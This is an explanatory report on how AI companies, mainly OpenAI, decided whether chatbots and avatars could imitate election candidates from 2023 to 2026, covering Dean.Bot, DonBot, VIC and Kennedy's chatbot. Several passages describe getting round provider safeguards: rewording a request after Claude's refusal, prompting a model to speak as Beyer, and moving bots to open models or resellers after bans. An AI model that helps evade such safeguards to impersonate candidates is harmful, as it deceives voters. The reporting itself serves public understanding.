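# AI Companies as Election Regulators: Who Decides Whether a Chatbot or Avatar May Imitate a Candidate

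## What candidate avatars are and who can stop them

A candidate avatar is a chatbot, cloned voice or generated video that speaks as a real candidate. Candidates have commissioned some avatars, usually to answer voters' questions around the clock. Supporters, opponents and satirists have made others without asking the candidates. Most election law predates such software. In the United States, the first body to shut down an avatar was OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which acted under its own terms of use in early 2024.

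The "Dean Machine" is a simple recent example. Clark Dean, an Atlanta businessman running in the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, launched the chatbot in April 2026. *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that when a user brought up Dean's low polling numbers and told the bot to "be honest" about his chances, it answered in the first person: "If I lose having made that case honestly, I can live with that." A language model composed that reply on the spot from positions and remarks the campaign had supplied.

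### How a candidate bot works

A campaign can rent a language model instead of building its own. Model providers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets the campaign's software send text to the model and get text back. The bot sounds like a particular person mostly because of the text that the software sends along with each question.

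*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how to build a bot that imitates a real person. The team built one that imitates their lead author in live chat, using ten years of his message history (434,085 messages). They split the messages into passages of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and stored them in a database that software can search by meaning. When a new chat message arrived, the software retrieved the 50 passages closest to the conversation so far and assembled a prompt of about 31,000 tokens. The retrieved messages took up about 25,000 tokens, a short autobiography 3,300, and brief profiles of the man's personality and writing style most of the rest. About 1,500 tokens were instructions to stay on topic, invent no biographical facts and avoid writing like an AI assistant. The software sent the prompt to Google's Gemini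 1.5 Pro, which the team had not modified, at a cost of 3.9 cents per call. It then displayed the reply at the speed of human typing.

A candidate bot can be built the same way, with speeches, press releases and a policy platform in place of the private messages. In 2024, Bentley Hensel, an independent candidate for Congress in Virginia, used OpenAI's API to make a bot of his opponent, Don Beyer. He built it from Beyer's official websites, his press releases and federal campaign finance data, according to KSL's *Virginia congressional candidate creates AI chatbot as debate stand-in for incumbent*. Campaigns often describe their bots as "trained" on a candidate's words. That can mean the retrieval described above, pasting documents into the prompt, or fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using examples of the person's writing.

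A speech model trained on recordings of the candidate can then read the text aloud, and a video model can animate a photograph. The campaign of Mike Collins, the Republican challenger to Democratic senator Jon Ossoff, needed only Ossoff's official Senate portrait to make a fake video of him.

Three papers assess how well language models imitate real people. For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) showed a cross-section of the British public answers to questions from a televised political debate programme. Respondents rated the imitated answers as more authentic and relevant than the real ones. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Lee and Duderstadt (2025) gave models access to each member's Twitter posts. They argue that the collection of models reasonably qualifies as a "digital twin", a virtual model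 that captures the relevant properties of the original and stays up to date. Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder test, because their judges were friends and colleagues of the man imitated. When the judges had to choose between the bot and a friend who was also pretending to be him, they picked the bot in 7 of 10 rounds. When they had to choose between the bot and the man himself, they chose correctly in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance.

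Voters are easier to convince than friends, because most have never met the candidate. Earlier work that the same paper reviews found that imitations that failed with a person's acquaintances did far better with strangers. A person's opinions are harder to imitate than their manner. Peng and colleagues, whose 19 studies the paper also reviews, compared people with bots, each built from more than 500 of that person's survey answers. On new questions, the bots' answers correlated only weakly with the people's own (r = 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A politician has a larger public record than a survey respondent, which should help, but only on subjects the record covers.

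### Consent and labels

The answers to most legal and policy questions about an avatar depend on whether the candidate agreed to it and whether it is labeled as AI.

The Dean Machine is authorized and labelled. The campaign's website displays its welcome text, which includes the words "I'm not Clark", beneath *Georgia GOP gubernatorial candidates meet voters in Canton* and other posts (Clark Dean for Governor, 2026). The most successful avatar with a candidate's backing so far may be the one Takahiro Anno used when he ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent in 2024. It answered 8,600 voter questions, and he finished fifth in a field of 56, according to *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025).

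A campaign can also leave an authorized avatar unlabeled where no rule requires disclosure. Several companies now sell bots that text voters in a candidate's style, and NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* names only North Dakota and California as states where a campaign must disclose the bot in its first message.

Hensel's bot, DonBot, was unauthorized, but he announced it as an AI stand-in for Beyer in a debate that Beyer had declined to attend. The 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in a primary was made without Biden's consent and was not labeled as AI.

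Some labels are easier to notice than others. Collins's video of Ossoff carried a small on-screen notice calling it a spoof, which critics said was barely legible on a phone. A label can also serve the candidate more than the voter if it lets the candidate enjoy the attention a chatbot brings while disowning any particular answer. Asa Hutchinson, a former Arkansas governor who sought the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, had a chatbot whose small print warned that its output was not to be attributed to him "verbatim" in interviews or advertising, according to The Daily Dot.

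Consent changes which harms to expect. An authorized bot may misstate the candidate's views, but it can also go wrong on other subjects. For *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment*, Swenson tested a phone bot that campaigned for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic congressional candidate in Pennsylvania. The bot used its own name, Ashley, so it was not an avatar, but the technology is similar. It described Daniels's positions accurately but gave out false information when the conversation moved to other topics. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting programmes for progressives, told NPR that people can also coax chatbots into saying "pretty horrific things". Such remarks are worse when they appear in the candidate's voice.

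The other worry about authorized bots is persuasion at scale. *Regulating AI Persuasion*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that in experiments during Canada's 2025 federal election, 1 in 11 voters who talked with a chatbot arguing for Mark Carney switched their stated preference to him. That is a large effect for one conversation, though a stated preference is not a vote. In persuasion experiments that Gizmodo describes, bots shifted opinions of candidates but hardly changed anyone's likelihood of voting. These bots argued for a candidate without posing as one, so the results don't show whether a bot is more persuasive when it speaks as the candidate. Authorized bots also collect information from voters. Clark Dean's campaign, Clark Dean for Governor, said in its launch announcement, *Georgia Gubernatorial Candidate Clark Dean Launches “Dean Machine”* (2026), that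 Dean and his team would review the questions and concerns voters typed in.

An unauthorized avatar can attribute false statements to a candidate even when its maker means no harm. Hensel said he wanted DonBot to be accurate, and in limited testing it mostly was. Yet it told a reporter that it had not officially endorsed anyone for president, when Beyer had endorsed Kamala Harris. The Ossoff video deliberately had him say that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram, a remark he never made. A video of Senator Chuck Schumer that the Republican senators' campaign committee released in 2025 falls between these cases. Rascius (2025) reported that it used his real quotations, though the footage was fake. One specialist interviewed by Jackson (2026) for NPR argued that the deception matters rather than the tool, since Photoshop or an actor can deceive people equally well. That is a fair objection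 to rules that single out AI, but it has less force against rules on chatbots, because an actor cannot hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Who can stop one

An avatar passes through several hands before it reaches a voter, and each of them can stop it.

The model provider is the first company that can stop a candidate avatar, using its usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with its models. OpenAI's policy forbids political campaigning, and its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* warns that violations can lead to account restrictions. Contract terms have no effect unless they are enforced, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) presents them as one part of a wider set of safeguards. A provider has five main ways to enforce such a rule. Most of them depend on the model running on the provider's own computers, so they work less well or not at all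 with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run.

| Measure | How it works against an avatar | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The model declines to pose as a real candidate | Comes with the files, but a user can train it away |
| Automated detection | Software scans customers' traffic for campaign use | The developer sees no traffic |
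| Watermarks | The generator hides a signal in images, sound or video that other software can read | A user can often remove the step that adds the signal |
| Warnings | The provider tells the customer to change the product | The developer rarely knows who the user is |
| Account termination | The provider cuts off the API and the bot stops working | There is no account to close |

Refusals are a weaker barrier than they sound because they can depend closely on wording, which the builder of a bot writes in advance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she made a harmless request for links to well-regarded progressive groups instead, it gave her voter guides. In October 2024, Hensel's instructions were enough to get OpenAI's model to state, as Beyer, "I firmly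 support a woman's right to choose."

Account termination works faster. OpenAI suspended Dean.Bot, a voice bot of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and a bot of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. But *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) records that Kennedy's bot returned after switching model providers. A provider can withdraw only its own model, and a customer who loses access can switch to a competitor or to one of the free models that Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* identifies as a way around OpenAI's restrictions.

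The application developer is the company or person who builds the bot on top of the model. Developers write the instructions, choose the source material and usually know which campaign they are serving, while a model provider looking at API traffic may not. Convos, a start-up that sells texting bots to campaigns, loads a candidate's biography and platform into its system, encourages clients to disclose the AI in the opening text and honours requests to stop, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The company chose these practices itself, and it encourages disclosure rather than requiring it. Some of its competitors refuse such work. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that he does not think using generative AI to communicate with voters is ethical, even with a disclaimer.

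The companies that carry a message can also restrict it. A social network can label a video or take it down, a phone carrier can block a sender, and Apple's phones can now filter campaign texts out of the main inbox. These measures don't affect a chatbot on a candidate's own website. Social networks also have little legal reason to act, because a federal law, Section 230, shields them from most liability for what users post.

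Besides the private companies, states can restrict candidate avatars. In May, Deseret News (2026) counted 29 states that either banned political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of a person) or required a label on AI-made content. Many of these laws are aimed at recordings and may not cover a text-only bot like DonBot. Federal law has no general disclosure rule for AI in campaigns. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, can pursue people who fraudulently claim to speak for a candidate, but it needs votes from four of its six members to act.

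Finally, a court can order an avatar taken offline or strike down the law that forbade it. A candidate who sues may not win. Three Virginia attorneys and an election watchdog thought Beyer would have little legal recourse against DonBot, provided Hensel did not use Beyer's likeness commercially or deceive voters with it. There was also little time for a lawsuit, because the debate was set for 17 October, less than three weeks before election day.

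### Why a company may ban what a state may not

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the courts hold states and government agencies to the same limit. Political speech gets the strongest protection, and even false statements get considerable protection. The amendment does not bind private companies. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), ruling that a private operator of public-access television channels did not become bound by the amendment just by giving others a place to speak. OpenAI can therefore refuse to serve a campaign for much the same reason that a newspaper can refuse an advertisement.

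In 2026, Georgia's legislators stopped short of a broad law on AI in campaigns because they were concerned about restricting speech. OpenAI did not have to weigh that objection. Its ban covers mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, so as written it applies even to a truthful, clearly labelled bot that the candidate ordered. If a state banned the same bot, it would be forbidding the candidate to campaign with it, and a court would almost certainly strike the ban down.

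## The suspension of Dean.Bot and the other candidate bots of 2023 and 2024

On 19 January 2024, four days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a voice bot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) describes the suspension as the first known case of OpenAI restricting the use of AI in a political campaign.

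OpenAI had enforced a rule on political use at least once before. In May 2023 FiscalNote, which sells data to lobbyists and advocacy groups in Washington, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to make their work more productive. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, OpenAI told FiscalNote that it could not advertise such a use. FiscalNote removed the lines from the release and added a note limiting the use of ChatGPT to "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

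### OpenAI's election rules of January 2024

OpenAI (2024) published its rules for the year's elections on Monday 15 January, the same week it suspended Dean.Bot's developer. Two of the rules apply to candidate avatars, and the company gave a different reason for each.

The first rule prohibited customers from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI said it did not yet know how effective its tools might be at "personalized persuasion", and that the ban would last "until we know more". The ban covered a candidate's own chatbot as well as an opponent's. The second rule prohibited chatbots that "pretend to be real people", such as candidates. It was meant to prevent deception, because people want to know whether they are dealing with a real person. Another rule banned applications that discourage people from voting or misinform them about how to vote.

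The impersonation rule was unclear about labels and consent. A bot that introduces itself as an AI arguably doesn't pretend to be anyone, but OpenAI did not say in its January post whether a label was enough, and it did not mention consent. When its spokesperson explained the Dean.Bot suspension a week later, she described the policy as a ban on "impersonating an individual without consent", which implies that a candidate could agree to an imitation. Under either version, the separate campaigning rule would still have stopped a campaign from cloning its own candidate.

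OpenAI's rules for its customers were broader than the legislation it supported. In May 2024 it endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill to ban deceptive AI-generated audio, images and video of federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions to protect free speech. OpenAI's own rules also covered clearly labeled bots, which a bill aimed at deception would probably not have reached, and text-only bots, which fall outside audio, images and video.

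### The super PAC, the contractor and the disclaimer

We Deserve Better, the group behind Dean.Bot, was a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. It registered on 1 December 2023 and reported spending about $2.9 million to support Phillips by March 2024, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025). Phillips was the only candidate it supported. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman gave it $1 million, and Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* quotes him calling the donation by far his largest investment in anyone running for office.

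Its founders were the Silicon Valley entrepreneurs Jed Somers and Matt Krisiloff. Krisiloff had been chief of staff to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told The Washington Post that Altman had met Phillips but had no part in the super PAC, according to The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction*. The connection gave OpenAI a reason to avoid the appearance of favoritism, though there is no public evidence that it influenced the decision.

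We Deserve Better hired Delphi, a start-up that makes digital clones of people, to build the bot. Delphi reportedly used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Visitors had to acknowledge a disclaimer before they could talk to the bot. The disclaimer described it as "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips" and "a fun educational tool", warned that it might say things that were wrong or "shouldn't be said", and advised people to take its answers "with a grain of salt".

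The bot repeated the point in conversation. The New Republic's *The A.I. Bot Version of Dean Phillips Is Way Better* reports that when its writer told the bot he preferred it to the real Phillips, it reminded him that it was "not the actual Dean Phillips". Few people could have mistaken it for the congressman.

However, a label could not ensure that the bot's answers matched what the candidate was saying. The same writer asked the bot whether diversity, equity and inclusion programs do more harm than good, and it answered that "the benefits outweigh the potential drawbacks when done right". That week Phillips's campaign had dropped the phrase "Diversity, Equity and Inclusion" from a heading in his online platform, around the time Ackman, a critic of such programs, sent his million dollars. The campaign insisted that its policy had not changed. Even so, a bot that Phillips did not control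 was giving a direct answer on a subject he had begun to word carefully.

### How Dean.Bot went offline

The events leading to the suspension began when The Washington Post asked We Deserve Better about OpenAI's ban on campaigning. Krisiloff told the paper on Thursday, 18 January, that he had then asked Delphi to take ChatGPT out of the bot and use open-source models instead. The new version stayed up until late on Friday. By then the Post had published its report, which noted that OpenAI's rules forbade campaign use. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account that night, and Delphi took the bot down.

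If Krisiloff's account is right, Dean.Bot was no longer running on an OpenAI model when OpenAI acted, so the company could not switch it off directly. It could still close the account of the bot's contractor, a start-up that presumably needed the account for other clients. That was enough to stop the bot because Krisiloff, who had found another model within about a day, had not found another contractor.

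Delphi apologized on Sunday to both OpenAI and We Deserve Better. It had mistakenly believed that OpenAI's terms would allow a political committee supporting Phillips to clone him. Dara Ladjevardian, one of Delphi's founders, told the Post that the company had not understood that super PACs "may not and did not coordinate with or seek permission from candidates", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*. He refunded the super PAC. The suspension also led Delphi to rewrite its own terms to forbid any use by "political organizations or individuals".

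Delphi's account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's spokesperson said the developer had been "knowingly violating" its policies. Krisiloff knew of the ban by Thursday, and Delphi presumably did too once he asked for the change of model. But Krisiloff said Delphi was by then moving the bot off ChatGPT. OpenAI did not explain in its statement what it meant by "knowingly."

On Monday, the day before the primary, visitors to the site found a notice of technical difficulties and the message "DeanBot is away campaigning right now!"

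### Campaigning or impersonation

OpenAI's stated grounds for the suspension were political campaigning and impersonating an individual without consent. Campaigning would have been enough by itself. A super PAC had paid for the bot to win votes for Phillips, and the January rule had no exception for bots that were labeled, accurate or approved by the candidate.

Impersonation would probably have been enough to justify the suspension too, but Delphi could have disputed it more easily. It could have argued that a bot with a compulsory disclaimer does not impersonate anyone, at least if impersonation means passing oneself off as someone else. It had no good reply on consent, because Ladjevardian conceded that the super PAC had not asked for permission.

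Asking the candidate to approve his own clone would have been risky for the super PAC. Federal law treats spending made "in cooperation, consultation, or concert" with a candidate as a contribution to that candidate, and super PACs may not contribute to candidates. Whether a communication counts as coordinated depends on who paid for it, what it contains and how the payer dealt with the campaign. A chatbot might not have met all three parts of that test, but asking for approval would have raised the question of coordination.

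We Deserve Better had particular reason for caution. Krisiloff and his brother had volunteered for Phillips's campaign until November 2023, and a complaint filed with the FEC in late January 2024 accused the super PAC of coordinating a television advertisement with the campaign. The FEC dismissed the complaint in 2025. OpenAI's consent condition was harder for a super PAC to meet than for a campaign, because a super PAC endangers its legal status by seeking the candidate's consent, which a campaign has from the start.

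The later cases help to separate campaigning from impersonation as grounds for action. OpenAI acted against a bot in Wyoming that imitated no one, and it cited only campaigning. There is no known case from 2023 or 2024 of OpenAI shutting down a candidate avatar, such as a satirist's bot with no campaign behind it, for impersonation alone.

### Kennedy's chatbot and the Microsoft route

Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign put a chatbot on its website in early 2024, when he was running for president as an independent. Jackson and Harper report that the bot was suspended and came back with another provider. WIRED's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Microsoft-Powered Chatbot Is Back Online* (2024) supports a different reading, in which OpenAI may never have acted.

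The campaign got its model through LiveChatAI, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, rather than directly from OpenAI. LiveChatAI used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, sells access to OpenAI's models under Microsoft's own terms. Neither Microsoft nor LiveChatAI banned campaigns from using its service. Microsoft told WIRED that its customers were not bound by OpenAI's terms and that the bot had broken none of Microsoft's rules.

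The bot disappeared on Sunday, and visitors saw the words "Chatbot not found". It was back on Monday afternoon, roughly 24 hours later. WIRED asked Microsoft, OpenAI, LiveChatAI and the campaign what had happened, and none of them answered. Any of the four might have taken it down, or it may have had a technical fault. WIRED did not report a change of model or provider. For now, the case is strong evidence that a campaign could avoid an OpenAI ban by buying OpenAI's models from a reseller, but the evidence that one escaped the ban by switching providers is weak.

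Kennedy's bot also differed from Dean.Bot by reporting the candidate's opinions in the third person, with phrases such as "Bobby has stated", so it was a campaign chatbot rather than a candidate avatar in the strict sense. The campaign had made it and described it as an interactive list of frequently asked questions for supporters, so it plainly raised the issue of campaigning, though not of impersonation. OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no indication the campaign was building directly on its services, and suggested that LiveChatAI might be using an OpenAI model through Microsoft.

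Authorization did not make the bot's content safer. When asked repeatedly whether vaccines cause autism, the bot correctly said that Kennedy believed in a link, though that belief is false. When reporters in New York and Alabama asked how to register to vote, it sent them to a page about registering with Kennedy's party in California. OpenAI's January rules prohibited any application that misrepresented voting procedures, regardless of who had made it.

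### VIC and the Wyoming ballot

On 31 May 2024, Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, filed to run for mayor. He promised to let a chatbot he had built make the city's decisions, and named it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, reports that VIC was modeled on GPT-4 and that Miller offered to serve as its "meat avatar". VIC imitated no real person, so nobody had to consent to it, and Miller advertised that it was an AI.

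Wyoming officials had to decide who was running for office. Secretary of State Chuck Gray objected to the candidacy, and city, county and state staff began looking into whether VIC was eligible, Wolfson (2024) reported in *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming's First AI Candidate*. A computer program is not a registered voter, so it could not be a candidate. Miller's answer was, "You're voting for me." Gray's office also objected that Miller had put "Vic" on his filing instead of his full name, WRTV reported.

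State rules required Miller himself to be the named candidate, according to Nover's *Introducing VIC, your AI mayor*. In July, Laramie County announced that Miller would be on the primary ballot and that "there is no Artificial Intelligence (AI) candidate running for office in Laramie County", as quoted in Fox Business' *Wyoming mayoral candidate promises to let OpenAI bot govern capital city*. Miller remained free to promise that he would do whatever a chatbot told him.

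OpenAI instead acted against the software, a GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that a user customizes with instructions and documents. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had "taken action against this GPT" for breaking its rules on political campaigning, according to the Wyoming Tribune Eagle's *OpenAI to pull the plug on AI mayor candidate*. By 19 June, CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) had reported that OpenAI had shut down its tools for two AI political candidates, including VIC.

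OpenAI's shutdown of VIC did not take full effect at once. Miller learned of it moments before an interview with Fox News, and Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* reports that he still had access to VIC's technology. VIC was still answering questions when the Tribune Eagle interviewed him on a Thursday, after receiving OpenAI's statement. Miller told the paper that each time he logged on he wondered whether it would be there. He later relaunched the service, according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*. In late August Thier still described it as a chatbot modeled on GPT-4, so it seems to have returned on an OpenAI model.

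Voters were less divided. In the primary on 20 August Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes and came fourth of six.

### DonBot and the move to open models

The clearest unauthorized case is DonBot, which challenger Bentley Hensel built to imitate Representative Don Beyer in a debate. Bensinger described it for Reuters on Tuesday, 8 October 2024, after Hensel gave him an exclusive preview, and it was offline by Wednesday morning. "Open AI has decided to ban my accounts," Hensel told the local television station WUSA9 (*Virginia candidate created AI bot of incumbent Beyer to debate him*, 2024).

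DonBot broke both of OpenAI's rules by serving one candidate's campaign and imitating another candidate without his permission. The only evidence of OpenAI's reason for the suspension comes from Hensel. In *Use of Cloudflare AI for Political Campaigns*, a question he posted to a developers' forum, he wrote that OpenAI had suspended him for using its platform in his political campaign. He did not mention Beyer's consent. Beyer's spokeswoman had told Reuters that Beyer would not take part in the debate, but she did not say whether his campaign would try to stop it. There is no public sign that Beyer complained to OpenAI.

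Hensel rebuilt the bot on open-source models in time for the debate on 17 October. A robot icon with the word "DonBot" under it represented Beyer, and a robotic voice that didn't imitate Beyer's read out the answers, according to BusinessWorld's *Virginia congressional candidates debate incumbent's AI*. This partly met the advice of Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, who had told Reuters that the organizers needed to be "very clear that it is an AI". The event drew few viewers and had a few glitches.

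Hensel concluded that rules on providers were pointless because DonBot now ran on open-source models. "You cannot regulate the models," he told Pope (2024) in *"DonBot" brings AI to this year's political cycle in Virginia*. His own forum post weakens the argument. He had moved his code to Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and software, and was asking whether it allowed political campaigns because he wanted to know before the debate if he would have to move again. An open model still has to run on a computer, and anyone who rents one from a company is subject to that company's terms, although a technically skilled candidate can avoid them by using his own machine.

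Hensel was also a software engineer, and he had published his code. Eight days would have been a short time for a campaign without those skills to replace a banned bot.

### Suarez, Palmer and the comparison

Two other candidates used avatars without any known response from a provider. Francis Suarez, the mayor of Miami, had a chatbot during his brief run for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023. OpenAI was already policing political uses by then, as FiscalNote had found. But we don't know which model Suarez's chatbot used, so we can't count it as a violation that OpenAI overlooked.

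Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat, beat Joe Biden in the party's 2024 presidential contest in American Samoa "while extensively leveraging AI avatars", according to Schneier on Security. Palmer used the avatars himself, so consent is not in doubt. It is again not established which company's models he used. The win made him an attractive example for people who sell such tools, but he got 51 votes to Biden's 40, too few to show that the avatars made a difference.

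| Bot | Model | Consent of the person imitated | Label | Who drew attention to it | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suarez's chatbot (2023) | Not established | Not established | Not established | No known complaint | None known |
| Dean.Bot (January 2024) | Reportedly GPT-4, then open-source models | No | Yes, before any conversation | The Washington Post | OpenAI suspended the developer about a day after the paper's questions |
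| Kennedy's chatbot (early 2024) | OpenAI models, through Microsoft | Yes, the campaign's own | Spoke of Kennedy in the third person | WIRED | Microsoft found no violation; offline for about 24 hours, unexplained |
| Palmer's avatars (2024) | Not established | Yes | Not established | No known complaint | None known |
| VIC (June 2024) | GPT-4 | Imitated no one | Yes | Local press, then Wyoming's secretary of state | OpenAI acted within nine days of an early press report; Miller later relaunched it |
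| DonBot (October 2024) | OpenAI's API, then open-source models | No | Yes | Reuters | OpenAI banned Hensel's accounts by the next morning |

The three bots that OpenAI is known to have stopped all had a campaign purpose and a developer with a direct OpenAI account, and all had drawn a journalist's attention. Neither deception nor a candidate's objection explains why OpenAI stopped these three. All were openly artificial, and none of the people imitated in the six cases is known to have complained to a provider. In two of the six, the person imitated had plainly agreed to it.

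### Whether enforcement followed the press

The timing suggests that OpenAI acted when reporters noticed a bot. It suspended Delphi about a day after the Post's questions and banned Hensel the morning after the Reuters story. In Wyoming, Cowboy State Daily's *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* (2024) reported on 10 June that VIC ran on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had acted by 19 June. Even the FiscalNote case began with a public announcement.

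A plausible mechanism is that a company relying on finding violations after they happen will first find those reported in newspapers. On the day OpenAI published its election rules, a Mozilla Foundation researcher asked its model for campaign material and got it with "no special prompting tricks needed". OpenAI had evidently not trained or instructed the model to refuse such requests. It could still have reviewed customers' traffic afterward, but the researcher had received no response when he wrote up the test.

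Press attention did not always bring results, however. In March 2024 The Decoder (2024) found chatbots with political content in OpenAI's GPT store, where users share customized versions of ChatGPT. After repeated inquiries OpenAI said that it had added a new system of human and automated review, but the political bots were still in the store. The store then held more than 330,000 public GPTs, which may explain why OpenAI missed some, but not why it left up bots that a news site had asked about. Kennedy's chatbot is another exception. WIRED established through its questions that a campaign was using OpenAI's models, yet the bot was running again within days.

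Press coverage seems to have prompted OpenAI to look into the bots, and what it could do then depended on who its customers were. Delphi, Miller and Hensel had accounts with OpenAI. Kennedy's campaign was two companies removed from OpenAI, which would have had to press Microsoft, and Microsoft saw nothing wrong.

The evidence cannot show how much OpenAI did on its own initiative. Bots enter the public record mainly because journalists write about them, so a list of known cases will make enforcement look as if it followed the press. If OpenAI closed the account of a candidate for county commissioner, nobody outside the company would know unless the candidate complained. The intervals are also less informative than they look, because Dean.Bot was only days old when the Post asked about it and Reuters got an early look at DonBot, so OpenAI had little chance to find either one first.

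OpenAI did enforce one of its image rules without waiting for reporters. It estimated that in the month before the November election ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. It is easier for software to refuse a request that names a famous person than to recognize that an ordinary-looking chatbot belongs to a campaign. OpenAI published no comparable figure for bots. A count of the accounts it had closed for campaigning, with the source of each tip, would largely show whether it also found those bots without reporters' help.

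### What campaign professionals reported

The known suspensions also leave out campaigns that read the rules and never built a bot. Researchers can reach some of these campaigns through interviews. Jackson and Harper conducted 20 interviews in late 2024 for *Promise and Peril*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that works on civil rights and technology. The center's summary of the results concluded that company policies had "helped prevent nefarious uses of AI" in that year's campaigns (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025).

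Delphi's case shows one way this could happen. After OpenAI closed a single account, Delphi, which had been willing to clone a candidate, stopped all political work. A campaign that approached it a month later would have been refused without ever hearing from OpenAI. Contractors like Delphi have other customers to protect, so they have more to lose from a suspension than Hensel or Miller did, who both soon had their bots running again.

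Twenty interviews can't measure how common such effects were. People who work on campaigns also have reason to present their profession as careful, and those most willing to deceive voters are unlikely to volunteer for an interview. The center also favored such rules. Its *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024) had urged AI companies to adopt and enforce election rules, including a ban on generating realistic images, video and audio of political figures. Harper was still calling on them to build such programs "quickly" in July, halfway through the election year. The interviews are better evidence that professionals knew about the companies' rules and took them into account than that the rules kept the 2024 election clean.

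According to WIRED, OpenAI was the only major provider in March 2024 that explicitly prohibited campaigning with its models. The terms of service of Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral did not address politics directly. A campaign could usually find another provider whose terms allowed what OpenAI forbade. In 2025, the center warned that even the existing norms were "crumbling" as voice cloning and image generation improved.

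## What the providers' rules say in 2026

In early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly identical rules barring campaigns from using their models to build an avatar of any candidate, even the campaign's own. OpenAI still bans campaign chatbots, even clearly labeled ones, while Anthropic has since replaced its ban on campaigning with rules against deception. Updated usage policies from both companies took effect in November 2026, just after the midterm elections on 3 November.

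### OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots

OpenAI's usage policies, which took effect on 20 November, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (demobilization means discouraging people from voting). The ban on campaigning also applied during the midterms, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to it.

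OpenAI defines campaigning in a help article linked from its policies, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The advocacy can be direct or implied, and the message can be text, sound or pictures. OpenAI gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled", but tells campaigns to ask whether they are setting up a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution.

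The article prohibits candidate chatbots outright. Its list of banned uses includes "public-facing campaign chatbots, agents, or automated systems" that interact with voters, donors, supporters, the media or the public. The ban applies even if the candidate approved the bot, it carries a label and its answers are accurate. The restrictions cover all users, so they apply to a supporter who builds a bot at home as well as to a campaign. Clark Dean's "Dean Machine" would violate the policy if it ran on an OpenAI model, even though Dean launched it himself and it carries a label.

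OpenAI permits much other campaign work. ChatGPT may help draft a speech that a person will deliver, suggest slogans, summarize polling or write internal memos. It may not write emails or texts tailored to groups of voters, even if staff review each one before it is sent. A candidate can therefore read aloud an answer that ChatGPT wrote, but a bot may not give voters the same answer in the candidate's name. In January 2024, Fung reported for CNN in *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It’s been tried before* that politicians and their campaigns were not allowed to use the company's tools at all. Either that was a loose summary or OpenAI has since narrowed the ban.

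OpenAI has also changed its reason for the ban. In 2024 the company said it did not yet know how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion. Now it says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) similarly presents the ban as a measure for while society is still working out norms for AI in politics, but names no condition for lifting it. While the ban lasts, however, people can adapt only to campaign bots built on other companies' models.

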